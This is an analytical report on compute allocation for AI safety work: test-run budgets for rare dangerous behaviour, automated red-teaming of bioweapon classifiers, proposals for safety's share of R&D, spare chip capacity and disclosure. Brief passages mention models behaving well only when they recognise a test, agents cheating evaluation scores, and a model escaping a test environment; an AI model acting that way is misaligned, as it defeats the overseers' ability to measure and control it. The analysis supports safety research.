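Tests for dangerous behaviour need compute because testers have to run them many times. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate is one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs. If each run takes two agent-hours, and an agent-hour costs $22 as in the alignment experiment, the first test costs about $130,000 and the second $1.3 million. Capability tests also need many runs. A model that completes a cyberattack in 1 percent of attempts will probably fail ten times out of ten, but has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

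A small test budget can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues argue that evaluations can demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, because the model might show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. Testing each additional setting takes more compute.

Automated red-teaming also uses compute to make testing more thorough. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic compared an automated system with people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Both looked for weaknesses in three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. On eight questions for each generation, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the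 bounties took weeks to months.

Anthropic designed and judged this comparison itself. It reports how long the system ran but not how much compute it used, and a two-day run could use a handful of chips or thousands. The result still shows that a developer with a fixed number of human testers can find more weaknesses by using more compute, so human labour isn't a firm limit, at least for this kind of testing.

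More compute would do little to improve some safety tests. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. METR added that this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Running the old tasks more times wouldn't have improved the estimate much, because people first had to design harder tasks and establish how long they take a skilled person. Extra runs also don't help if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

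### Whether safety teams are short of compute

The clearest case of a shortage is OpenAI's Superalignment team. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Leike then moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote a study with Wen and colleagues that opens by describing a shortage of people instead: "Today's alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers." They explain that Anthropic has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them.

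Both accounts can be right, since they describe different companies two years apart, and Anthropic's researchers may have had better access to chips. But the shortage of people reported in 2026 is a poor argument against giving safety more compute, because Wen and colleagues give it as their reason for building agents that turn compute into alignment research. If agents can do part of people's work, a shortage of people is a reason to buy more compute.

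Recent staff moves have probably also changed how much compute each safety researcher has. The number of weeks OpenAI staff worked on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. If OpenAI's compute for that work had stayed the same, each researcher would have had 44 percent less. Anthropic's transfers of technical staff to safety work could have a similar effect unless the company also moves compute to that work.

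A developer could measure any shortage by recording how many chip-hours its safety researchers request, how many they receive and how long they wait. Those numbers would be more informative than safety's share of compute. A team that gets 6 percent of R&D compute and has all its requests approved isn't short of compute, unless its researchers have stopped asking for experiments they expect managers to refuse.

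### How much more research extra compute would buy

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research depends on people and compute, and credits it to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The rate of software progress, meaning improvement in algorithms and training methods, is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

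Labour includes work done by AI, and compute is used to run experiments. Tadepalli reasons that each input limits the value of the other, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and compute is wasted without ideas worth testing.

| Change in inputs | Rate of progress, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Compute doubles | 1.37 times |
| Labour doubles | 1.46 times |
| Both double | 2 times |
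| Labour rises tenfold, compute stays the same | 3.5 times |
| Compute rises 4.7-fold, labour stays the same | 2 times |

The formula's result is close to at least one separate guess. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates that Anthropic's overall R&D would run twice as fast once AI made its researchers about 3.5 times as productive. For the same productivity gain, with compute fixed, the formula gives a speedup of 1.99 times.

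Applying the model to safety suggests that a modest shift of compute would slow capabilities research only slightly. If safety's share of R&D compute rose from 6 to 12 percent and nobody changed jobs, safety research would run 37 percent faster. Capabilities research's share would fall from 94 to 88 percent, and it would run about 3 percent slower. The effects are uneven because safety starts with so little compute.

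However, Greenblatt and Tadepalli chose their exponents to describe capabilities research, not safety research. There is no comparable estimate for alignment or interpretability, and the true exponent probably differs between kinds of work. If the compute exponent for safety research were 0.2, doubling its compute would speed it up by only 15 percent. If the exponent were 0.7, as might be true of automated red-teaming, the gain would be 62 percent. The formula also doesn't show whether a 37 percent gain in safety research is worth a 3 percent loss in capabilities research, because it doesn't measure the two in the same unit.

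A constant share of compute can support more safety research if the total grows. If safety's share stayed the same while Anthropic's spending on R&D compute grew fivefold in the year to mid-2026, and prices didn't change, the formula implies that safety research roughly doubled its pace with no extra staff. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the problem grows. The models that safety researchers study became larger and more capable in the same year, and capabilities research sped up too.

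### What agents do to the need for compute

Agents reduce the time researchers spend on experiments, but they increase the amount of compute researchers can use well. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt is more sceptical in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He finds it very unlikely that AI helps as much as having every employee work four hours for each hour they work now, which is a stricter version of the claim.

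If labour became four times as productive while compute stayed fixed, research would run 2.1 times as fast, according to the formula. Each additional chip-hour would also add 2.1 times as much research as before, because researchers would have more experiments waiting to be run. If compute also quadrupled, research would run four times as fast.

Companies seem to respond to this incentive, but the size of the response is disputed. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused it. Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure,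 arguing that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to expand R&D compute in proportion. He calculates that allowing for this brings AI's own contribution below half. If he is right about capabilities research, a developer that gives its safety team AI agents but no more chips for experiments will get much less than the full benefit of those agents.

The agents also run on compute, so when they do all the labour, both terms in the formula depend on chips, and doubling a team's compute doubles its research. Favaro and Clark reach the same conclusion without the formula. They write that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute, and that if AI could build its own successors, compute would largely determine the pace of progress.

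Alignment research is still some way from that point. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, meaning measures of success on which agents can improve their scores without cheating. The work agents can't do limits how much they can speed up a project. If designing the measure takes a tenth of a project's time and agents finish everything else instantly, the project runs ten times as fast, and extra compute won't make it any faster.

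### Whether safety teams would use more compute well

Ready-made problems for experiments like the $18,000 one could run out quickly. Six percent of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in the first half of 2026 would have been about $356 million, enough for nearly 20,000 such experiments. Soni reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once in August, so together they could supply the experiment's 800 agent-hours in less than two minutes. Probably no one could write thousands of important alignment problems with scores as clear as this experiment's. So compute probably isn't what limits Anthropic's cheap experiments on small models.

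Agents can also waste compute. Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without assigning each a different research direction. The agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers, and they improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. A list of vague directions was enough to prevent this, but a person had to think of providing it. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

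Some safety work has found little to fix. Anthropic's October update describes an automated check of whether the data and scores used to train Claude matched the company's published principles for its behaviour. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later run on a sample of training data flagged nothing. A clean result offers some reassurance, but running the check on ten times as much data would probably not have taught Anthropic ten times as much.

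This evidence supports extra compute for particular uses rather than for safety as a whole. Large-scale tests of alignment methods, repeated runs to find rare behaviour and automated attacks on safeguards can all make use of more. If a team lacks good measures of success, a general increase could produce many high scores but few methods that work on a real product.

### The proposal for one-third

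Bengio and colleagues propose a far larger increase. In the version of their paper published in *Science* in May 2024, they call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, which they describe as comparable to what those organisations spend on making AI more capable.

Their main reason is that investment in capabilities has far outpaced work on controlling them. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, while investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. They also argue that improving models is unlikely to solve safety problems on its own, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They think more R&D has a good chance of making progress on many of these problems because researchers have done comparatively little work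 on them.

These reasons support a large increase but don't establish that a third is the right share. That would require estimating what the last dollar spent on safety achieves compared with the last dollar spent on capabilities. The publication figure is also a weak guide to company budgets, since developers don't publish all their research and a paper can cost from a few hundred dollars to millions.

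The proposal covers budgets, which include salaries, so a company could meet it by hiring people while barely changing its compute allocation. It also covers more kinds of work than most definitions of safety compute. The research areas that Bengio and colleagues list include reducing bias, making models behave reliably in new situations, and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. Developers already do some of this work to sell their products, and they could get closer to a third by relabelling it as safety research.

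Applying the one-third share to compute alone would have meant Anthropic spending about $1.98 billion in the first half of 2026, more than five times the amount at 6 percent. The labour and compute formula implies that, with the same staff, safety research would run 2.2 times as fast and capabilities research 14 percent slower. Much of the extra compute would be hard to use well at first, because there are too few good measures and large experiments that are ready to run. A developer could avoid some waste by raising the share in stages.

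Another objection is competition, which Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate. They warn that without breakthroughs in safety, developers have to choose between building unsafe systems and falling behind rivals willing to take more risk. If only one company moved to one-third, its capabilities research would slow while its rivals' research would not, which is a reason to apply a minimum to every leading developer at once.

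### Taking the compute from customers or from capabilities

Unless a developer buys more chips, it has to take extra safety compute from serving customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two options with an economic model of an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The developer in the model starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent in serving customers.

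Taking compute for safety work from capabilities research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each advance but prolongs the period of danger at the current level of capability. Customers lose either way, because a delay makes them wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when the research finishes.

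Whether customers alone should give up compute, or capabilities research as well, depends on how much of the compute can serve customers at the end of the period. If the share is more than about 63.5 percent, customers should give up compute now, because finishing sooner is so valuable to them. If it is less, capabilities research should contribute as well. In Gan's example, customers end up with 95 percent if all the research chips can switch to serving them and 45 percent if none can, so the answer depends on how adaptable the chips are.

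The larger the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, the less delay each unit taken from it causes. Gan calculates that when research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, taking compute from capabilities research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip freed from research. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, and Gan treats this as above the 64 percent threshold. But the 73 percent includes free access to Claude and safety research itself. Subtracting the most that free access could have cost leaves 66 percent, and subtracting the 6 percent of that spent on safety leaves about 62 percent. Because this is a minimum estimate, Anthropic could be on either side of the threshold.

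In the model, moving compute from customers to safety, most heavily at the start, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. These results limit lost services to about two months' worth. Early safety research helps more because it reduces the danger in every later month. Gan presents these as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, not as forecasts. The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute, regardless of the total amount, which favours raising the share. If absolute amounts matter, as Leike argued when he defended OpenAI's promise, growth in total compute would also help safety research, even if safety's share stayed the same.

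### Compute for outside researchers

AI companies give some of the compute for safety testing to people outside the companies. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work.

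Free tokens let a nonprofit run tests it might not be able to afford, and they cost the developer less than customers would pay for them. But they also let the developer limit how thorough the tests can be. A tester with enough tokens for 300 runs has only a 26 percent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. A tester who depends on the next allocation may also hesitate to criticise the company providing it, even if nobody threatens to withhold it.

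Tokens are enough to question a model but not to retrain it or study its internal calculations. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require on-site access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development, including the ability to inspect its internals and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). Fine-tuning a frontier model takes chips as well as permission, and the proposal doesn't specify who would pay for the chips. Bengio and colleagues also argue that national AI oversight institutions need far more money and talent than governments plan to give them. METR works with one of these institutions, the UK's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

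Outsiders can do some useful research without a developer's help. Wen and colleagues ran their main experiment on two freely available Qwen models and published the code and data, so a university group with $18,000 could repeat it. The same group could not repeat the follow-up test on Claude Sonnet 4, however much money it had, unless Anthropic let it use the model and the production training system.

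Some outside safety reviews depend little on compute. METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, relied on internal data and staff interviews. The main limit was on what METR could publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it risked helping other developers move faster. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who funds them and what access they get.

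## How much capacity is spare when demand peaks

When a safety team suddenly needs more compute, for example to test a model that has broken out of a test environment, its company can rent more chips, stop other work or use spare chips. "Spare" can refer to several kinds of capacity, which differ in how quickly the team could use them and in who would have to give them up.

Idle compute consists of installed chips that are switched off, broken, waiting for work or held as replacements. Replacements should be counted separately, because a developer keeps them ready so that a training run can restart soon after a machine fails. Surge capacity is what a developer keeps free in case customers send more requests than expected. Interruptible compute consists of chips running work that can stop at short notice, such as an experiment or summarising documents that a customer wants by tomorrow.

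### Counting what is left

A developer's spare capacity at peak demand is the number of chips it has installed, minus those that have failed, those serving customers, and those running work it won't interrupt. Chips kept as replacements or for surges in demand also don't count as spare, unless the developer is willing to risk a stalled training run or an outage.

An estimate of spare capacity should start from the number of chips installed rather than the number purchased. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running at that point if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

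DeepSeek published enough figures in early 2025 to do part of the calculation. *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a copy of DeepSeek's account from the cloud vendor Atlas Cloud, covers 24 hours of serving the models V3 and R1. DeepSeek used 278 nodes at peak and 226.75 on average, with eight H800 chips in each node. It served customers from all its nodes at the daytime peak, then moved some to research and training at night.

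Serving used 2,224 chips at its peak and 1,814 on average. An average of 410 chips, or 18 percent of the peak fleet, were therefore free for other work, though none were free at the peak.

The average of 1,814 chips matches DeepSeek's reported costs. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, running that many chips for 24 hours costs $87,072, the daily total DeepSeek gave. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025) reported the same total, but it gives the 24-hour period as midnight to midnight, while Atlas Cloud gives it as noon to noon.

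Spare capacity that averages 18 percent can still vary widely over a day. DeepSeek would have had the same average if it had used all 278 nodes for 16 hours and about 124 for the other eight, leaving 55 percent of the fleet free at night and none during the day. DeepSeek had already given the free chips to its researchers, so any urgent testing would have taken chips away from their work. DeepSeek's figures leave out broken chips and any machines that it never used for serving.

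Suppose a hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips. Each month 4 percent of them fail, and repairs take half a month, so 2 percent are broken at any time. The developer uses 40,000 chips to serve customers at the busiest hour, keeps another 4,000 (10 percent more) free for surges, and has a final training run that it won't stop. Its traffic is 2.6 times as high at the busiest hour as at the quietest, following the daily pattern that *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) takes from a public marketplace for AI models.

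| Chips | Busiest hour | Average hour | Quietest hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Broken | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Held as replacements | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serving customers | 40,000 | 27,600 | 15,400 |
| Kept free for surges | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Final training run | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Left for urgent work | 23,000 | 35,400 | 47,600 |

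Most of the 23,000 chips left at the busiest hour would be running experiments or generating data, so using them would mean stopping somebody's work. If managers were also willing to stop the final training run, as OpenAI was in August 2026, the number would rise to 53,000, which is a bigger change than the one between day and night.

### How much serving leaves free

Zhu calculates that a fleet just large enough for the marketplace's busiest hour would be 69 percent busy on average, or 63 percent with a 10 percent safety margin. That leaves 31 to 37 percent free, compared with DeepSeek's 18 percent. The measures differ because DeepSeek counted a node as occupied even when it wasn't working at full speed.

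A developer with customers around the world may have less spare capacity at night than one with customers in a single country. *SkyWalker* (2025), a study of serving across several regions, finds that demand peaks at a different hour in each region, and that buying enough chips for the combined peak costs 40.5 percent less than buying enough for each region's own peak. A company that pools its regions in this way has fewer chips left over when demand falls in any one region.

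Swings in demand are regular. *WarmServe* (2025) predicts the peak load in each five-minute window with an average accuracy of about 93 percent, using traffic from previous days and the most recent windows. A developer could therefore schedule routine safety tests for hours when chips will probably be free, though an incident could require urgent tests when demand is at its peak.

The best measurements of how much computing capacity a company could lend come from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) replayed a week of traffic on 1,100 Nvidia H20 chips that served rarely used models. They assumed that a model's chips were freed after a minute without requests and returned when the next request arrived. If the model took five seconds to return, about 38 percent of chip time, equivalent to 417 chips, could go to other work. If it took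 four minutes, as a restart from disk might, less than 8 percent of chip time could be used this way, even with the idle period before release tuned separately for each model.

Shi and colleagues call the 38 percent an idealised upper bound. It assumes that borrowers always have work to run and that all of a model's machines become idle at the same time. Borrowers would also have to return each chip to its original model about 99 times a day. Half of the free periods last about a minute or less, but periods longer than an hour make up 59 percent of the free time. A red-teaming run that needs an uninterrupted hour would fit only in those longer periods.

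These models also had unusually little traffic. About 3,000 more chips in the same group served models with no customer traffic, which Ant keeps running for later tests and in case it has to go back to an older version. A frontier developer whose customers want more than it can serve would have far fewer chips on models with little or no traffic.

Tencent has tried lending idle chip time on a larger scale. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran interruptible work alongside customer traffic on 8,054 chips in production, pausing that work within a millisecond when a customer's request arrived. The system raised the cluster's utilisation by 34.6 percent, which the paper equates to saving 2,170 chips, and customers waited less than 5 percent longer for an answer to begin. A company that does this has less idle compute to report, because interruptible work now uses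 some of it.

Research clusters have idle time too, but it is harder to use. On one cluster for developing language models, described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), training jobs that used 17 to 32 machines kept their chips 98 percent busy at the median. The median was 23 percent for jobs on one machine and 18 percent for jobs on two. The scheduler counts those chips as taken, so another team can't use them even when they are mostly idle.

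Idle chips may also be hard to use. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters in which many chips were idle, but they were often scattered across separate machines, lacked matching CPUs or were reserved. Scattering matters less for red-teaming than for training, because thousands of separate test runs can use different machines, as long as each machine or small group of machines can hold the whole model.

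### Failures and replacements

Large training runs need replacement hardware because failures are common. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips. It also cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips. That is roughly one failure a day for every 1,600 chips on the Korean cluster and every 2,100 at Meta. At either rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

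The Korean cluster used 60 machines for training and kept three as replacements, or about 5 percent of the total. Larger clusters can keep a smaller share in reserve. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), ByteDance estimates how often a single machine fails, calculates how many are likely to fail at once, and keeps enough replacements for 99 percent of cases. The number needed depends heavily on how reliable the machines are. BlueLM's developers cut their daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, according to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). If those are rates per machine, ByteDance's rule would require about 31 replacements for a cluster of 1,000 machines at the old rate and four at the new one.

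Broken machines can stay out of service for some time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that the vendor had to repair many of the faults.

Machines held as replacements can do other work until they are needed. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes replacing a failed training machine with one that has been generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning. Other machines then take over the replacement's unfinished attempts. Both the failed machine and its replacement must be the same type and in the same data centre. A safety team could similarly run tests on replacement machines, as long as the tests could stop whenever the training run needed the chips back.

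### What can run within minutes, hours or days

How quickly a company can switch chips to testing depends mostly on whether the model to be tested is already loaded on them. The estimates below are based on measurements at Ant Group and Microsoft, and don't include the time the company takes to decide whose work to stop.

| Time needed | Chips that could run urgent tests | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
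| Seconds to a few minutes | Chips already serving the model to batch customers or kept free for surges | Speeds promised to customers |
| Several minutes | Chips of a suitable type with the model stored nearby | Memory and loading time |
| Hours | Chips in another region, or in a training run that has to save its progress first | Network and security |
| Days or longer | Chips that need new software or a new rental agreement | Chip type and contracts |

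The first delay comes from memory. A chip can't run a model until the model's weights are in its memory, and large models leave little room for a second one. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a 373-gigabyte model takes up a third of the memory on each of eight large chips. Their system keeps an idle model's weights in the machine's ordinary memory and can have it running again in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes when starting the same model from scratch.

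Setting up a model can take minutes or hours, depending on the network and the location of the chips. At Microsoft, it takes about 10 minutes if the model's weights are stored in the same region as the chips and about two hours if they have to come from another region, according to *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025). If the model is already loaded, switching chips between internal use and outside customers takes about a minute.

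Software written for Nvidia chips doesn't run on Google's or Amazon's without changes. Anthropic runs Claude on all three, so it can use almost any of its chips for tests. A developer that has prepared its models for only one type is limited to chips of that type. Some tests also involve retraining a large model to see whether its safeguards survive. This takes many chips with fast links between them, so scattered machines or one-minute gaps in customer traffic wouldn't help.

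Security may be the tightest limit on the spare compute available for testing an unreleased model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their most sensitive models inside restricted clusters. A company with 20,000 interruptible chips elsewhere could use them for urgent tests of such a model only by copying the weights to a less secure place during an emergency.

People whose work is interrupted also lose some of what they have done. Shi and colleagues found that pausing interruptible requests produced 22 percent more output for the same chip time than cancelling and restarting them. A large training run can restart from its last saved copy, but this may be slow. On the Korean cluster, recovering from a failure took a median of 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours by hand, although a planned stop should go more smoothly.

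Urgent red-teaming may need few chips. DeepSeek's 226.75 nodes produced 168 billion output tokens in a day, or about 740 million each. Suppose a safety team needs 30,000 test runs, each producing 100,000 tokens, to look for a one-in-10,000 behaviour. At DeepSeek's rate, about four nodes could complete these runs in a day. The 51 nodes that DeepSeek had free on average could complete them in about two hours.

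Beyond some point, adding chips would not make tests finish sooner. DeepSeek's models wrote about 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, so a single run of 100,000 tokens would take nearly 80 minutes however many chips the team had. The estimate assumes that the tests resemble ordinary customer traffic, which had 3.6 tokens of input for each token of output. Tests of agents may need several times as much compute, because agents reread long records of their own work. Even so, a frontier developer could probably find enough chips for tests that only run a model. It would be harder to have some of those chips in a secure cluster with the right model loaded.

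### Shortage in 2026

Developers had little spare compute for peaks in demand in the first half of 2026. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an April Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that token use on OpenAI's platform for businesses rose from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said she was spending a lot of time looking for last-minute compute and that the company was giving up projects for lack of it. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free chips for coding and business products.

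Anthropic had frequent outages. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, its service for developers was available 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April. It was therefore down for about 23 hours, compared with 13 minutes for a service with the 99.99 percent availability that established cloud providers usually achieve. Not every outage comes from a shortage of chips, but a company with plenty of spare capacity would probably have had fewer.

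Anthropic also tried to move demand away from its busiest hours. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled most users' five-hour usage limits outside the weekday peak of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). It then made sessions run out faster during the peak. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports an Anthropic employee's estimate that about 7 percent of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Weekly limits stayed the same, so the change mainly affected when people used Claude.

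Renting Colossus 1 in May let Anthropic relax these limits. On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool and ended the tool's peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers, according to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Anthropic therefore gave much of the new capacity to customers immediately.

The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of user complaints, reports that in August OpenAI brought back a five-hour cap for some ChatGPT subscribers, after dropping it earlier in the summer. Usage limits are weaker evidence of shortage than outages, because a company can also use them to steer heavy users towards more expensive plans.

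A shortage leaves less compute idle, but a developer may still be able to free some up by interrupting other work. While Anthropic was rationing compute to customers, it could still have stopped some of its R&D to run an urgent safety test, though this would have set back its next model.

### How cloud providers sell spare capacity

Cloud providers rent chips in three main ways. A customer who reserves chips for months or years gets a lower price and a guaranteed supply. An on-demand customer pays more but can start and stop at any time, if chips are available. An interruptible rental, usually called a spot instance, is cheapest, but the provider can take the chips back at short notice.

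*SkyWalker* calculates that renting chips on demand would cost 2.2 times as much as reserving enough for the combined global peak, even if the number rented matched traffic perfectly in every region. A developer with steady demand therefore has good reason to reserve chips and find other uses for them at night.

Spot instances come from capacity that a provider hasn't sold and isn't using itself. Jaiswal and colleagues report that Microsoft at times offers a quarter of the instances in a region to outside customers as spot capacity, then reclaims them when it needs them for its own products. *ShuntServe* (2026) finds that spot supply is smaller and less stable for AI chips than for ordinary processors. Supply also shrinks when demand for chips peaks. The spot price of a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months of early 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. A developer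 that planned to rent spot chips in an emergency might therefore find few available, and its tests could be interrupted.

AI developers sell something similar to their own customers. Zhu found that on one large marketplace in October 2026, the median price was half the standard rate both for batch work and for "flex" service, which may be slow or unavailable at busy times. Batch customers typically agree to wait up to a day for their results, so a developer can postpone their work for a few hours and use the chips for urgent tests. DeepSeek also uses prices to shift demand. Its September 2026 price list, cited in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), has a peak rate of $3.96 per million output tokens and discounts at other times.

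Selling interruptible work can also help a provider afford more spare capacity. Zhu proves, within an economic model, that a provider that sells such work should keep more capacity for its interactive users than one that doesn't, because it can earn money from the extra chips whenever there is no surge. The same reasoning applies to chips set aside for safety emergencies. A developer could run cheap batch work on them every day and stop it when a safety team needed them.

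Chips under a reservation aren't available in the same way. The tenant has paid for guaranteed use and may have built its own service on them, so a provider that took them back would normally break its contract. SpaceX, for example, can't count Colossus 1 as spare for its own lab while Anthropic is renting it. Only Anthropic can decide to stop the jobs running on those chips, within the terms of the rental.

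Long contracts are also becoming more common. In late 2025, the cloud provider CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 percent and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. As providers commit more of their chips to long contracts, they have fewer to offer at short notice.

### Public reserves for emergencies

The United States has a plan for an emergency computing reserve, though AI incidents weren't its main focus. In 2020, government agencies, companies and universities lent computers to pandemic researchers through the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), published by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, proposed a permanent version that the government could activate in a national crisis.

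The National Strategic Computing Reserve would consist largely of computers that belong to its members. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSTC releases blueprint for COVID-inspired National Strategic Computing Reserve* lists its planned functions, which include recruiting members from government, industry and universities and agreeing in advance on how they would provide extra capacity or be paid back. This would avoid negotiating over reserved chips during a crisis, but members would still have to interrupt other work. OODA Loop notes that lending computers during the pandemic delayed other science and engineering projects.

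So far, the plan has a pilot office, whose members include the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. NITRD compares the plan to the national stockpile of medical supplies and gives a goal of "pre-positioned resources and pre-approved access protocols". The activities it lists are a tabletop exercise, with a report in December 2024, and a workshop in March 2025. It doesn't say how much compute the office holds or can call on.

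The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, argued in August 2026 for a separate compute reserve for the military, citing the war with Iran. According to SCSP (2026), the number of tokens US forces processed daily rose about 45-fold during the first 38 days of the war. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon already regards compute as a major bottleneck for its use of AI. In a crisis involving both AI and national security, the armed forces might compete with safety researchers for the same chips.

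Neither reserve would automatically help with an urgent test of a frontier model. The civilian one is meant for public needs, so a private developer might not qualify. Its computers would also need chips that could run the developer's model and enough security to protect the model's weights. Before an emergency, a government could agree with developers on which sites they would trust and test a model there. For the 30,000 test runs in the earlier example, a site with a few hundred suitable chips might be enough.

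## What outsiders can measure and what companies must disclose

Outsiders can estimate how much compute an AI developer has and sometimes how much it uses for research, but only the company's own records show which computing jobs were safety work. Each public source is incomplete, and people fill the gaps with substitutes such as staff numbers.

### What each source shows

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
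|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Total spending on compute and on R&D | How R&D spending divides by purpose |
| Chip sales and data centre power | The size of a fleet | What the chips are doing |
| Leaks and court records | Occasional internal figures and disputes | Definitions, bases and later periods |
| Model reports | Which tests a developer ran on a model | The compute behind the tests, and research not tied to a release |
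| Voluntary metrics | The safety share itself | An outside check and a common definition |

Filings are the most reliable of these sources because a company that misleads investors risks lawsuits and penalties. But US accounting rules require only a total for R&D, so even Anthropic's detailed prospectus doesn't include the share spent on safety. Filings from Alphabet and Meta are even less useful because they cover the whole company, not just its AI lab.

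Estimates based on chips and power can miss a large change in how a developer uses its GPUs. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August 2026, most of the freed GPUs went to other models, so someone watching the data centres' power use would probably not have noticed the change.

The only figures for how much compute OpenAI's Superalignment team received came from leaks. Leaks depend on someone being willing to talk, and that person may not know the company's total compute or may have a grievance. Courts can compel a company to hand over records, but only those relevant to the case, and the Musk trial was about OpenAI's structure.

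Model reports, often called system cards, describe the tests that a developer ran before releasing a model, but the number of tests is a poor guide to the compute they used. Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs for break-ins. At DeepSeek's serving rate and $2 per chip-hour, those runs would cost about $70 if each produced 1,000 tokens and about $730,000 if each produced 10 million. A larger model would cost more per token, but the second figure would still be about 10,000 times the first. Many leading companies also stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

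Only metrics that companies publish voluntarily, such as Anthropic's 6 percent, directly measure the share of compute that goes to safety. The company chooses what period the metric covers, how to count work that is only partly about safety, and whether to publish again.

### Counting safety staff

In March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint reported that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so at most 3.4 percent of their staff worked full time on safety.

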